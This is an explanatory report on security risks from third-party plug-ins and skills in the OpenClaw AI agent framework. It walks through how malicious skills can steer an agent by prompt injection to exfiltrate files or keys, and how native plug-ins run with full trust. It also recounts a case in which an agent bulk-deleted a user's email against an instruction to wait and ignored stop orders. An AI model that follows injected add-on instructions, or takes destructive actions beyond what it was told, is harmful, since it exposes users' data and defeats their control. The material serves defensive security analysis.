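# Security risks of weakly controlled plug-ins in open-source AI agent frameworks such as OpenClaw

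## What OpenClaw is and how add-ons extend it

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) and carries out the steps the model chooses, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. Users can install third-party add-ons that connect OpenClaw to new services or enable it to do new tasks. Strangers write most of these add-ons, and each one has much or all of the access the user has given the agent.

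### From weekend project to foundation

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 while playing with AI coding tools to try to organise his digital life, according to the AFP interview in Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives Clawdbot as the launch name, but the blogger Simon Willison (2026) found two earlier names by running a script over the project's version history. The project began on 24 November as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and became CLAWDIS in early December and CLAWDBOT on 4 January 2026. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

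By then the project was famous. On GitHub, the site that hosts its code, it had over 114,000 stars around the time of the last renaming and 196,000 by mid-February. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) lists about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies other developers made to modify) on 26 August. A star is only a bookmark, and the number of people who run OpenClaw is much less certain. In July the project reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week but didn't explain what counts as one.

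The first rush appears to have passed. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 16,832 changes to the main code repository in May 2026 and 7,124 in June. Development continued, however. On 30 August OpenClaw released version 2.0, which combined more than 16,000 contributed changes, roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, released in October, added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

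In February Steinberger announced on the blog steipete that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. In July OpenClaw introduced the foundation, a US non-profit with a full-time staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Nvidia and Microsoft have both built products on OpenClaw, while China's cybersecurity authorities have issued warnings about it.

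### One request, step by step

OpenClaw illustrated version 2.0 with a small errand. A user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father. The user doesn't want to search old email for the receipt, so they tell the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother. If the user gives that instruction over Telegram, a handful of components determine what happens next. Suwansathit and colleagues mapped these components as they stood in April 2026.

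The message first reaches a channel adapter, code written for that one messaging service. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts and passes the message to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process, which connects the messaging channels, the model, the tools and the add-ons. The Gateway queues messages from the same conversation and starts a run of the agent.

The agent runtime, the component that manages the model, now assembles a prompt. It places standing instruction files, the text of any loaded skills and the earlier conversation ahead of the new message. It sends all of this to the model, which may be a company's online service or run on the user's own hardware. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it returns a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to perform an action, in this case searching the user's mail for a receipt. The runtime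 handles some calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and forwards others through the Gateway to a separate process that runs commands on the user's machine.

That process checks the command against a list of allowed commands, checks for an approval, and runs it. If the operator has set up a sandbox, the command runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment whose access to the computer the operator can restrict. Otherwise, the command runs directly on the machine with full access to its files and processes, which is called host execution. The output goes back to the model as text. The model reads the receipt, issues a second tool call to message the brother, and writes a short confirmation, which goes back through the Gateway and the adapter to the user's phone.

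An outside observer would see two chat messages and a text to a relative. In between, the model's output became commands on a computer, and whatever text the model had read along the way helped determine which commands. An attacker who can't change a conventional program's code has to find a bug in it, but Suwansathit and colleagues point out that an attacker here can also try to influence the model through any text that reaches it.

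How much this matters depends on what the agent can reach, which in a typical installation is a lot. In February 2026, Willison asked his own OpenClaw to list its tools, and the list included reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, managing the resulting processes, searching the web and controlling a browser. Shell access is the broadest of these because it lets the agent use any other program installed on the machine. The agent can also reach credentials. Setup in version 2.0 starts from what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and API keys (secret strings that programs use in place of passwords). *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists API keys, chat histories and financial documents among the data a vulnerable skill may expose.

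An OpenClaw agent with ordinary access can cause harm without an attacker or a malicious add-on, as a case Willison recorded in February shows. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until instructed. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses its conversation history to fit within the model's limits, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk through shell commands. Yue sent several orders to stop from a phone, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the deletion.

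### Native plug-ins, skills and ClawHub

Add-ons come in two main forms, and they work so differently that it's worth being careful about which one is at issue.

A native plug-in is a code module that OpenClaw loads into its own process. It comes with a manifest, a small file that describes the plug-in to OpenClaw. *Plugin internals*, the project's architecture reference, lists fifteen kinds of capability that a plug-in can register. A plug-in might connect OpenClaw to Microsoft Teams, a model provider, a speech service or a web search engine. Plug-ins can also add tools for the model to call, background services, and hooks, which are functions that OpenClaw calls at set points. Some hooks run just before OpenClaw builds the prompt, so a plug-in can change what the model reads.

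OpenClaw first reads a plug-in's manifest, without executing any of the plug-in's code, and checks whether the operator's configuration enables the plug-in. If it does, OpenClaw loads the code and calls the plug-in's registration function, which declares what the plug-in provides. From then on, the plug-in runs as ordinary software, and its code executes even if the model is given no information about it.

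A skill is a folder built around a file of written instructions named SKILL.md. Wang and colleagues divide a typical skill into three layers. The metadata describes what the skill is for and when it applies. The instructions tell the agent, in plain language with some example code, how to do the task. The supporting resources include files such as reference documents, templates and scripts. A skill for the iPad errand might explain which mail program to use, what receipts from large shops look like and how to word the answer.

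A skill can work through written instructions alone. OpenClaw places these in the model's context when a session starts, and the model follows them by issuing tool calls that were already available to it. If the skill's folder includes a script, the agent can run it with the same shell access it uses for everything else. Xiong and Zhang write that a skill, unlike a conventional software library, carries little or no executable code yet produces real side effects on the host. They distinguish between what a skill's text declares, what the host's policy permits, and what the agent does when it acts on the text. The same skill can therefore be harmless on a locked-down machine and dangerous on one with unrestricted shell access.

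The difference matters when reviewing an add-on before installing it. A native plug-in is code, which is laborious to review, but the computer will do exactly what the code specifies. With a skill, the reviewer has to predict how a language model will interpret a page of English on a particular machine, alongside everything else in the conversation. The distinction isn't absolute, because OpenClaw also accepts packages called compatible bundles, which it treats as content and does not load as code. In current releases, these mostly contain skills.

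ClawHub is the public registry from which users install skills and plug-ins. It works roughly like a phone's app store. Authors publish, users search and install, and each listing shows download counts, stars, comments and automated scan results. Xiong and Zhang found 65,175 skill listings there in June 2026.

Other open-source agents use the same skill format as OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang treat agent skills as a general kind of software artifact and measured ClawHub as one registry of them. Agents similar to OpenClaw have also multiplied. Willison observed in February that "Claw" was becoming a generic name for agents that run on personal hardware and communicate through messaging apps. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just named five smaller ones, including NanoClaw, which has a core of about 4,000 lines of code and runs everything in containers by default. A malicious skill is a hazard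 for any agent that reads it and has enough access to carry out its instructions. The danger from a native plug-in depends more on how each framework loads code.

### Security terms

A handful of ideas from ordinary software security make these risks easier to describe.

A trust boundary is a point where a system checks requests instead of assuming they are legitimate. For example, a bank's server checks every transfer that arrives from a customer's browser, even though the bank designed the page that sent it. OpenClaw has a trust boundary where the channel adapter checks who sent a message, but none between its core code and a native plug-in, because the two run in the same process.

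Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. A torch app on a phone should work without access to the contacts, and a user has good reason to be suspicious if it requests that access. The iPad errand needs only enough access to search one mailbox and send one message, far less than a shell provides.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. Browsers run code from unfamiliar web pages in a sandbox so that it can't open the user's documents folder. OpenClaw's Docker containers serve the same purpose, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that the framework did not itself enforce isolation, so the protection depends on how the container is configured.

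A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or content that they install from a source they trust. For example, someone could buy a popular browser extension from its author and send out a malicious update. Everyone who already had the extension would get the new version without having done anything careless. Of the 470 OpenClaw security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, only 28 concerned the distribution of plug-ins and skills. This is weak evidence that add-ons are a minor problem, because most advisories describe flaws in the framework's own code. A malicious skill can work without such a flaw, since the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in skills.

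In a prompt injection, text that a model is given as data gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a web page and finds hidden text telling it to disclose information from its context. An email assistant that summarises incoming mail has the same weakness, because anyone can send it a message. Malicious skills make the attacker's job easier, because OpenClaw already treats skill text as a trusted source of instructions and the attacker doesn't have to disguise them as data.

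A component's blast radius is everything that can be harmed if it turns malicious or fails. If someone uses the same password for a web shop, an email account and a bank, the bank is within the blast radius of a break-in at the shop. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, a successful attack on OpenClaw could at worst run arbitrary code on the user's machine, steal data, leave persistent back doors, and spread to other people who install skills from the same channel.

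## What authority an add-on receives when it is loaded

How much damage an add-on can do depends mostly on whether it is a native plug-in or a skill. When OpenClaw loads a native plug-in's code, the plug-in gets all the rights of the Gateway process. A skill gets no rights of its own, but it instructs a model that already has tools, and those tools often provide nearly as much access. OpenClaw rebuilt much of its plug-in loader during 2026 and added several checks before installation, but as of the November 2026 documentation, a loaded plug-in still has the same rights as OpenClaw's own code.

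To compare the two, suppose a freelancer gets invoices as email attachments and wants the agent to file each one by supplier and month and add a line to a spreadsheet. A stranger has published an add-on that does this. In the first case, it is a native plug-in, a small JavaScript program that gives the model a sorting tool and runs a background service that checks for new invoices every hour.

### From manifest to running code

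OpenClaw's architecture reference divides loading into four steps: manifest and discovery, enablement and validation, runtime loading, and "surface consumption", in which the rest of the program starts using whatever the plug-in has registered.

During discovery, OpenClaw looks for plug-ins in folders the operator has configured, in the agent's workspace, in a global plug-in folder and among the plug-ins that ship with the program. It reads each plug-in's manifest. The invoice sorter's manifest would give an id, a name and a schema for its settings, such as the destination folder. OpenClaw can use this file alone to list the plug-in, validate its settings and draw a settings form before running any of the plug-in's code.

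According to OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry*, the framework also rejects a plug-in at this point if its entry file resolves to a location outside the plug-in's own folder, or if any user of the machine can write to that folder. If the plug-in didn't ship with OpenClaw, its files must also belong to root or to the account that runs OpenClaw. These checks make it harder for another user of the machine to add or alter a plug-in, but an invoice sorter that was already malicious when the freelancer installed it would pass all of them.

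In the enablement step, OpenClaw checks whether the plug-in may load. The operator can set an allowlist, a denylist and a per-plug-in switch. According to OpenClaw's user guide, *Plugins* (as of May 2026), the denylist always takes precedence, an allowlist with entries admits only the plug-ins on it, and an empty allowlist counts as unset and blocks nothing. Plug-ins in the agent's workspace stay off until the operator enables them, which is sensible because a workspace may contain project files from anywhere.

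The allowlist is weaker than it looks because it matches only ids. According to OpenClaw, an entry neither verifies where a plug-in came from nor selects between two copies with the same id. Under the May rules, OpenClaw searched the workspace before its own bundled plug-ins and used the first match. The rules documented in November close part of this gap. Allowlisting an id does not by itself let a copy that OpenClaw happens to find in the workspace replace a bundled plug-in with the same id.

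A plug-in receives its authority when OpenClaw loads it at runtime, importing the module into the Gateway process and calling its registration function. Importing a JavaScript module runs any top-level statements, so third-party code executes before the plug-in has registered anything. If registration then fails, OpenClaw removes the plug-in's contributions from its registry and records the error, but this can't undo what the code has already done, such as reading a file and sending it somewhere.

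As a rule, OpenClaw reads information about a plug-in before running its code, but it may load a trusted plug-in's entry code, without activating the plug-in, to find out which capabilities it offers. The inspection command reads only the manifest and stored records in its ordinary mode, but imports the code in its runtime mode. The ordinary mode is therefore the safer first check for an operator who is suspicious of a plug-in.

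In the last step, the rest of OpenClaw reads the central registry. The sorting tool becomes one of the tools the model can call, and the background service starts its hourly check. Core features don't call plug-in modules directly. OpenClaw's stated reason for this design is maintainability. The design keeps the program orderly but doesn't restrict what the plug-in's code can do.

According to the July 2026 documentation, OpenClaw loaded packaged JavaScript through the ordinary loading function of Node, the runtime that executes the Gateway. By November, OpenClaw was making a private copy of each third-party plug-in's source before loading it, recording digests (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for managed installations, and replacing running plug-ins without restarting the Gateway. This helps ensure that OpenClaw runs the code it examined, even if someone edits the files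 in the meantime. The same documentation states that OpenClaw's rules about who owns a plug-in's resources do not sandbox native plug-ins.

### What a plug-in can do inside the Gateway

An operating system generally grants rights to a process according to the account that started it, and doesn't distinguish between modules within that process. Once the invoice sorter is inside the Gateway, the operating system treats its request to open a file the same as a request from OpenClaw's core. OpenClaw describes a malicious native plug-in as equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process. The spring 2026 documentation, a copy of which is kept in a fork called openskynet, already used almost the same wording.

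The plug-in therefore has two kinds of power, one of which comes from what it registers with OpenClaw. It can register tools, hooks, background services, messaging channels, model providers and terminal commands. It can also add methods that other programs can call on the Gateway, and web routes, which are addresses on the Gateway's web server that pass requests to the plug-in's code. Some of these are sensitive even when the plug-in works as advertised. A model provider must receive the prompt to pass it on, and a messaging channel handles whatever people write to the agent.

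A plug-in also gains power from the process it runs in, even if it registers nothing. It can read and write files, open network connections and start other programs, as far as the Gateway's account permits. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model* notes that OpenClaw keeps API keys for model providers in configuration files, and that anyone who gains access to the file system could extract them. OpenClaw rejects configuration files that every user of the machine can read, which helps against other accounts but not against a plug-in, because the plug-in runs under the account that owns the files. *Plugins extensions*, an anonymous and undated guide, says that OpenClaw's programming interface also gives a plug-in the full configuration directly, including sensitive values. The guide is weak evidence, but a plug-in that can open the configuration file could read those values without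 the interface.

OpenClaw restricts some of what it passes to plug-ins. According to the May guide, third-party hooks that receive conversation content work only if the operator has turned on a setting for that plug-in. This would stop a non-malicious invoice sorter from receiving every message through a registered hook, but it doesn't stop malicious code in the same process from looking for stored conversations on disk.

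OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* describes how a plug-in can pause a tool call, or an operation of its own, until the user approves or denies it. The invoice sorter could use this to ask before moving a file. However, the plug-in's author has to write the request into the code, and a malicious author would leave it out.

A plug-in has at most the permissions of the account that runs the Gateway. OpenClaw's official Docker image uses an ordinary account within a container, so a plug-in starts with access to the container and any folders the operator has connected to it. If the operator runs the Gateway as root directly on the machine, the plug-in also has root permissions. Sandboxing only the agent's shell commands does not restrict the plug-in, because its code runs in the Gateway, outside the sandbox.

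### Advisory GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf

The clearest formal statement of this position is a security advisory, GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), dated 3 March and identified as GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf. It concerns a helper function that OpenClaw gives plug-ins to run operating-system commands. According to the advisory, plug-ins run in-process and OpenClaw treats them as trusted code, so a plug-in that runs a command is acting within the trust it already has.

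The rest of the entry resembles one for an ordinary vulnerability. It classifies the weakness as command injection, lists every version before 2026.2.19 as affected and recommends upgrading. It rates the severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, without explaining the score. The score is for an attacker who works over the network, needs no account or user action, and can make limited changes but read nothing. This poorly describes a malicious plug-in, which somebody has to install and which can then read every file within its reach.

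Upgrading to 2026.2.19 removes the warning from a dependency scanner, but plug-ins can still run commands afterwards. An operator could easily mistake the upgrade for a fix, although the advisory's summary uses the phrase "trust-boundary clarification".

OpenClaw's position is reasonable, because if the project restricted the helper function, a malicious plug-in could still start programs through Node's built-in functions. A check that is so easy to bypass might do more harm than good if operators relied on it, so it's better to tell them plainly that there isn't one. But nearly all of the protection then has to come from outside the process or from a person deciding, before loading, whether to trust the plug-in. That decision is hard for someone like the freelancer who wants some invoices filed.

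### A manifest that describes and a manifest that restricts

OpenClaw's *Plugin manifest* requires only two fields, the plug-in's id and the schema for its settings. The dozens of optional top-level fields cover things like the channels the plug-in owns, its catalogue category, its icons and suggested prompts. None of these fields limits which files the code may open, which addresses it may contact or which commands it may run, so the manifest does not work like a phone app's list of permissions.

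A plug-in's manifest can name folders of skills for the agent to load, so one installation may deliver both a plug-in and skills. The manifest can also define servers that offer the model more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An invoice-sorting plug-in with a short, harmless-looking main module could therefore still include instructions for the model and another program to run.

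OpenClaw enforces a few declarations, but they concern only the registry. For example, if a plug-in's setup code tries to register a model provider that its manifest doesn't declare, OpenClaw rejects the provider. This prevents confusion over which plug-in owns which provider. A plug-in can follow every such rule and still copy the freelancer's documents, because copying a file doesn't involve the registry.

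A manifest restricts a plug-in only if another component sits between the code and the resource and blocks any access the manifest doesn't list. The separate gateway project clawpatrol does this for network access by checking connections against an approved set. It also blocks any plug-in that declares a need for full host access until the operator explicitly approves it.

### From a skill file to a tool call

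Now suppose the stranger built the invoice sorter as a skill. Its instructions tell the agent to look for attachments that look like invoices, find the supplier's name and the date, move each file to the matching folder and add a row to the spreadsheet.

Loading the skill only copies its file from disk into the model's context. When the freelancer writes "sort this month's invoices", the model produces tool calls to list the attachments, read the first one, create a folder, move the file and update the spreadsheet. OpenClaw carries these out with the tools the agent had before the freelancer installed the skill.

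A skill's authority therefore comes from the agent that reads it and can't exceed the agent's own. If the operator has removed the shell and confined the file tools to one folder, the skill can't get the agent to read a key stored elsewhere, however persuasive its text is. The same settings would do little to restrict the plug-in, whose code doesn't need the agent's tools. On a machine with unrestricted host execution, which the next section covers, a skill has nearly as much authority as the plug-in.

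An add-on can also pass its authority to other components. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) describes this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose add-ons inherit all of the user's permissions. A skill can invoke a command, which can call a script, which can contact an MCP server. The user has approved only the installation, not the individual steps. The invoice skill could likewise tell the agent to run a script from the skill's folder to extract text from PDFs, and that script might call another program, with each step looking like a reasonable part of the job.

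### Why the model cannot reliably identify the author

While a skill is stored as a file, a program can check its location and owner, and possibly a record of its package, publisher and version. Most of this information is lost by the time the model processes the text. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the third-party skill and the user's message as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text.

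The agent runtime can label the parts of the model's input, and developers train models to give some labels priority over others. This helps, but the labels are tokens like the rest of the input, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. That tendency will usually hold in situations that resemble the training and may fail in others. The operating system, by comparison, refuses access to a protected file no matter how the request is worded. The model has no equivalent mechanism for checking that a sentence came from the operator.

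Even perfect labels would not solve the problem for skills. The correct label for the invoice sorter's text would be something like "instructions from a skill that the operator installed", and an agent is supposed to follow such instructions because providing them is the purpose of a skill.

Suppose the skill tells the agent to send a copy of each invoice to a bookkeeping address. A legitimate invoice sorter might well do that. The model could not recognise the instruction as theft without knowing whether the address belongs to the freelancer's bookkeeper, and neither the wording nor a label shows that. A sufficiently careful model might ask, depending on the rest of the conversation and how routine the text makes the step seem.

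The same information is missing from the model's tool calls. Each request comes from the agent, and nothing in a plain file operation or shell command identifies the sentence that led to it. A later check can still determine whether the agent may send email or read a certain folder, but it can't easily apply a stricter rule to actions the skill suggested than to actions the freelancer asked for. Compaction may make this worse, because a summary of earlier conversation can keep an instruction from a skill without recording that it came from a skill.

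### Integrity checks in early 2026 and now

At the start of 2026, OpenClaw relied heavily on warnings. According to its February documentation, OpenClaw already had the path and ownership checks. It also logged a warning at startup if it found third-party plug-ins while the allowlist was empty, and another if it loaded a plug-in with no record of its origin. Neither warning stopped the plug-in, and installed plug-ins were enabled by default.

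A scan at installation gave limited protection. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41377*, a failed security scan did not block the installation of a plug-in in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, so an operator could proceed despite a visible warning. OpenClaw's release notes for that version's beta list a change to install-time scanning of plug-ins and skills as a breaking change (one that might disrupt existing setups).

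OpenClaw now runs more checks before a plug-in's code can run. OpenClaw's *Install plugins*, as of October 2026, describes several. For packages from ClawHub, OpenClaw compares the download with the registry's digest. It also checks the registry's trust record for community releases and refuses any release that ClawHub has blocked. An operator can set an install policy that allows, warns about or blocks an installation, and no command-line option overrides a block. When OpenClaw installs a plug-in's dependencies from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, it turns off their installation scripts, which could otherwise run code before the other checks had finished.

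Installing a plug-in from outside ClawHub and OpenClaw's own catalogue triggers a warning and a request for confirmation. The September version of OpenClaw's installation guide rightly advises operators to "treat plugin installs like running code". In that version, a plain package name normally led to npm. By October the default had changed to ClawHub, and if ClawHub lacked the package, installation stopped without trying npm. This change matters because the same name can belong to different authors in different registries.

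The largest addition is capability consent, which was in place by September. Before OpenClaw installs an unofficial plug-in, the operator has to review and accept its capabilities. Plug-ins that ship with OpenClaw and verified ones from its own catalogue are exempt, but a local copy is not, even if it has the same name as an official plug-in. OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* lists an option for accepting capabilities when installing, enabling or reloading a plug-in. If an update needs a new review, OpenClaw keeps the previous version until the operator has completed it, according to its *Release notes*. OpenClaw also inspects the files again after the operator approves, so that consent given to an earlier version can't be applied to altered code.

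Requiring consent is considerably better than only writing a line to a log file. If a calendar plug-in suddenly requests permission to provide a messaging channel, a person now has to approve it. But the invoice sorter legitimately needs to declare a tool and a background service, and a malicious version would declare the same two. Consent also doesn't sandbox the code. Digests can expose tampering in transit by showing that the freelancer received the same bytes the registry holds, but a malicious author's own upload also has a valid digest.

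OpenClaw's control panel can show the files of a skill that comes with a plug-in before installation, so a person can read the instructions that the model would read. For catalogue packages, OpenClaw also checks the sizes and digests of those files against the selected version. People cannot predict from the preview or these checks what a model will do with the instructions.

Other frameworks are not necessarily stricter. Red Hat found that Claude Code add-ons installed from a repository had no version pinning and no content digest. Rerunning the installation fetched whatever was then on the repository's default branch, so one malicious change would reach everyone who installed after it. OpenClaw lets operators pin an exact version and recommends it, but an add-on installed from ClawHub without a version number continues to follow new releases.

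### The invoice sorter built both ways

The job is the same in both builds, and so is the access it requires.

| | Native plug-in | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the job needs | Read access to invoice attachments, write access to one set of folders and one spreadsheet | The same |
| What the add-on gets | Everything the Gateway's account can read, change, run or contact | Influence over every tool the agent has in that conversation |
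| When it can first cause harm | When OpenClaw imports the module, possibly before anyone sends a message | When the model acts on the text |
| Possible checks before installation | Code review, source confirmation, digest, install policy, capability consent | Reading the instructions and any scripts, scanning, digest |
| Possible checks at loading | Path and ownership checks, allowlist, validation of settings | The operator's choice of which skills the agent may use |
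| Possible checks during use | Limits outside the process, such as a separate account, container or virtual machine | Tool restrictions, approval of commands, a sandbox for the agent's tools |
| Evidence left behind | Whatever the author logs, plus any outside monitoring | Tool calls in the conversation history |

A malicious plug-in for sorting invoices can sort every one correctly while copying the Gateway's keys in the background. The model isn't involved in the theft, so a more careful model wouldn't prevent it, and nothing unusual has to appear in the chat. Removing the plug-in may not stop it immediately, because OpenClaw doesn't automatically close resources that a plug-in created for itself, and Node keeps modules in memory until the process exits. After removing a suspect plug-in, the operator should restart the Gateway and replace any keys the plug-in could have read.

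The malicious skill has to work through the model, so a defender has more chances to stop it. The model may refuse the instruction to send the invoices elsewhere, or the operator may not have given the agent a tool for sending them. If outgoing messages need approval, the freelancer will see the address, though a request to copy the bookkeeper may look normal.

A skill loses much of its security advantage over a plug-in if its folder contains a script. When the agent runs the script, OpenClaw can check the command that starts it, but the script then makes its own requests to the operating system without a tool call for each one. Outside a sandbox, the script has the rights of the account that runs it. A freelancer who approves a command to extract text from some PDFs may therefore give a stranger's script about as much access as a plug-in would have.

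## Default permissions and the trade-off between convenience and security

Unless an operator changes them, OpenClaw's default settings determine most of what an add-on can do. Three defaults in the *Security trust model* matter most: the whole Gateway is one trust boundary, the agent can run commands on the host without asking, and each agent can read every other agent's conversations. OpenClaw's developers chose these defaults deliberately and defend them openly.

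### Access after a standard installation

OpenClaw has one trust boundary per Gateway, so it checks who connects from outside but doesn't try to protect the people, agents and add-ons on the same Gateway from one another. It supports one operator per Gateway, or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's authority over its tools. If three colleagues use one agent through Slack and only one has access to the accounts folder, the other two can ask the agent to open it. OpenClaw lets operators assign named roles to teammates, but describes these as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation.

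An add-on therefore starts inside the boundary and not at some lower rank, whether it is a native plug-in or a skill.

By default, the agent can also run shell commands on the Gateway's machine, or on another computer paired with it, without an approval prompt. Sandboxing is off until the operator turns it on. If a skill includes an instruction to run a script, the script runs if the model follows that instruction. A freelancer who asked for a spreadsheet of invoices would see the finished spreadsheet but not the command. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default mode also adds no separate check for disguised commands.

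The third default covers sessions, which are stored conversations. OpenClaw gives agents tools to list, read and search sessions and to send messages to other agents. Unless the operator restricts them, these tools can reach every session on the Gateway, including other users' transcripts. If the freelancer has one agent for invoices and another for family matters, a skill installed for the invoice agent can get it to read what the family has told the other agent. By default, a sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those it has started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts.

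OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes two more such defaults. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages from one service to another, so a conversation in a browser can lead to a message on Discord. Upgrading an existing installation turns this setting on unless the operator had explicitly turned it off. Agents also have full access by default, which lets them have certain lasting changes made to OpenClaw's configuration without human approval.

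OpenClaw is much stricter about who may talk to the agent. It accepts connections only from the Gateway's own machine by default, and requires a token or password even for those. An unknown person who sends the agent a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. OpenClaw's priorities, in order, are to decide who can talk to the agent, decide where the agent can act, and assume that someone will manipulate the model.

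This order works well against strangers who send messages but does little about strangers who write add-ons, because the operator installs the add-ons. If someone unknown writes to the freelancer's agent on WhatsApp, the agent ignores them. If the same person publishes a skill and the freelancer installs it, the agent reads their instructions whenever a task seems to call for the skill.

### OpenClaw's case for open defaults

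OpenClaw defends full access as its chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups, where the program serves one operator and runs on that person's machine. On this view, a command from the agent is the operator's own command, and a terminal wouldn't ask the operator to confirm it either. OpenClaw advises operators to tighten the default when their circumstances require approvals or an allowlist.

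The second part of the argument is that an agent needs access to be useful. In its statement of aims, OpenClaw describes security as "a deliberate tradeoff: strong defaults without killing capability". In the errand with the father's iPad, the user didn't know where the receipt was, so they couldn't have listed in advance the folders and programs the agent would need. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, accepts this point in its guidance on OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) describes an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be much help.

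Interruptions are the third part of the trade-off. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes asking about every unlisted command as noisy for busy agents, but calls running commands without prompts (nicknamed "YOLO", for "you only live once") too blunt to be the only good option for everyday use. OpenClaw therefore added an opt-in auto mode, in which commands on the allowlist run directly and a separate model reviews the rest. The reviewer can approve a low-risk command for a single run and must pass anything doubtful to a person. OpenClaw left the default unchanged because it wanted to test the new mode in public and leave the choice to operators.

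This reasoning explains why OpenClaw describes host execution without prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX is short for user experience). The same reasoning determines how it handles security reports. It normally closes these kinds without action:

- prompt injection that doesn't also get past a permission rule, a login check or a sandbox
- attacks that assume hostile users sharing one host or configuration
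- an authenticated operator reading sessions or chat history on a shared Gateway
- missing permission checks for each user, where the reporter has mistaken a session's identifier for a credential
- an agent reading or messaging other agents' sessions under the default settings
- missing web protections on a Gateway that only its own machine can reach
- missing signature checks on incoming Discord messages, for routes that don't exist in OpenClaw's code
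- the lack of a second, command-by-command approval in the records OpenClaw keeps when it pairs another computer
- the mere existence of two settings that approve pairing automatically, one for networks the operator has listed and one for computers whose key OpenClaw has verified

OpenClaw's security policy applies the same rule to native plug-ins. A report has to show that something bypassed a boundary, for example by loading a plug-in without authentication. A plug-in that steals keys is malware but not, in OpenClaw's terms, a vulnerability. This rule works for developers, who need reports of things they can fix.

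The case for broad default permissions is weakest where OpenClaw's defaults contradict its own advice. OpenClaw tells operators to start with the smallest access that still works and widen it as they gain confidence, but a standard installation starts with nearly the broadest access. The project also publishes a hardened configuration that blocks shell commands and file tools but leaves messaging on. The invoice sorter would be useless under that configuration, which helps explain why it isn't the default. But many intermediate configurations would let the sorter open invoices without letting it open everything.

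### A stranger's add-on in a single-operator system

A user who installs a stranger's skill arguably no longer has a single-operator system. OpenClaw tells people who distrust one another not to share an agent, because each of them could direct it with its full authority. A skill's author can also direct the agent, through instructions that it will follow in every conversation where the skill seems relevant. If the author is malicious, the user is sharing the agent with an adversary, which OpenClaw says it doesn't support.

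A skill can also change after the freelancer has reviewed it, because OpenClaw can pick up an edited skill file mid-session and use the new text on the agent's next turn. The OpenClaw project therefore advises operators to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

OpenClaw leaves it to operators to decide whom to trust. It advises them to install plug-ins only from sources they trust, list the permitted plug-ins explicitly, pin exact versions and inspect the unpacked code. It also advises them to run anything they can't trust on a separate Gateway, ideally with its own operating-system account or its own machine.

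This is consistent, and most desktop software works the same way. Few people would report a flaw in Windows because a program they had installed deleted their photographs. But the comparison fits skills less well, because an operator can't tell from reading a skill what a model will do with it.

OpenClaw's own treatment of sources also weakens the reply. It counts ClawHub as a trusted source and exempts it from the warning about unfamiliar sources, although strangers publish there. Earlier in 2026, OpenClaw scanned plug-ins for dangerous code before installing them and blocked critical findings by default. According to its current guidance, it no longer does any such built-in blocking on the operator's machine. Operators now have to write an install policy to make these decisions, so those who rely on the defaults have lost a safeguard.

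Some people do isolate OpenClaw as the project recommends. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that users thought of risk mainly in terms of what the agent could access, which they set when they installed it rather than during a task. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented cloud server to keep it away from personal files, and another hesitated to connect it to a company's data and tools. Defaults matter more for people who haven't thought about their settings. IMDA writes that accepting the risks of broad access should be an intentional decision and not the result of overlooked defaults. OpenClaw's developers call its default intentional, but they are describing their own decision, while IMDA is referring to the operator's.

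### The invoice sorter under three settings

What a stricter default would cost depends on the task. Take the skill version of the invoice sorter and a month with 40 invoices. For each one, the agent runs one command to extract the text and another to move the file, which makes 80 commands. OpenClaw's documentation implies roughly these results for a malicious version:

| | Full access without prompts | Allowlist with prompts | Sandbox |
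|---|---|---|---|
| Steps interrupted | None | Up to 80 in the first month, and fewer once the operator has permanently allowed the programs | None once the operator has set it up |
| Tasks that stop working | None | Unattended runs that reach an unlisted command | Anything that needs files or programs the operator hasn't made available inside the sandbox |
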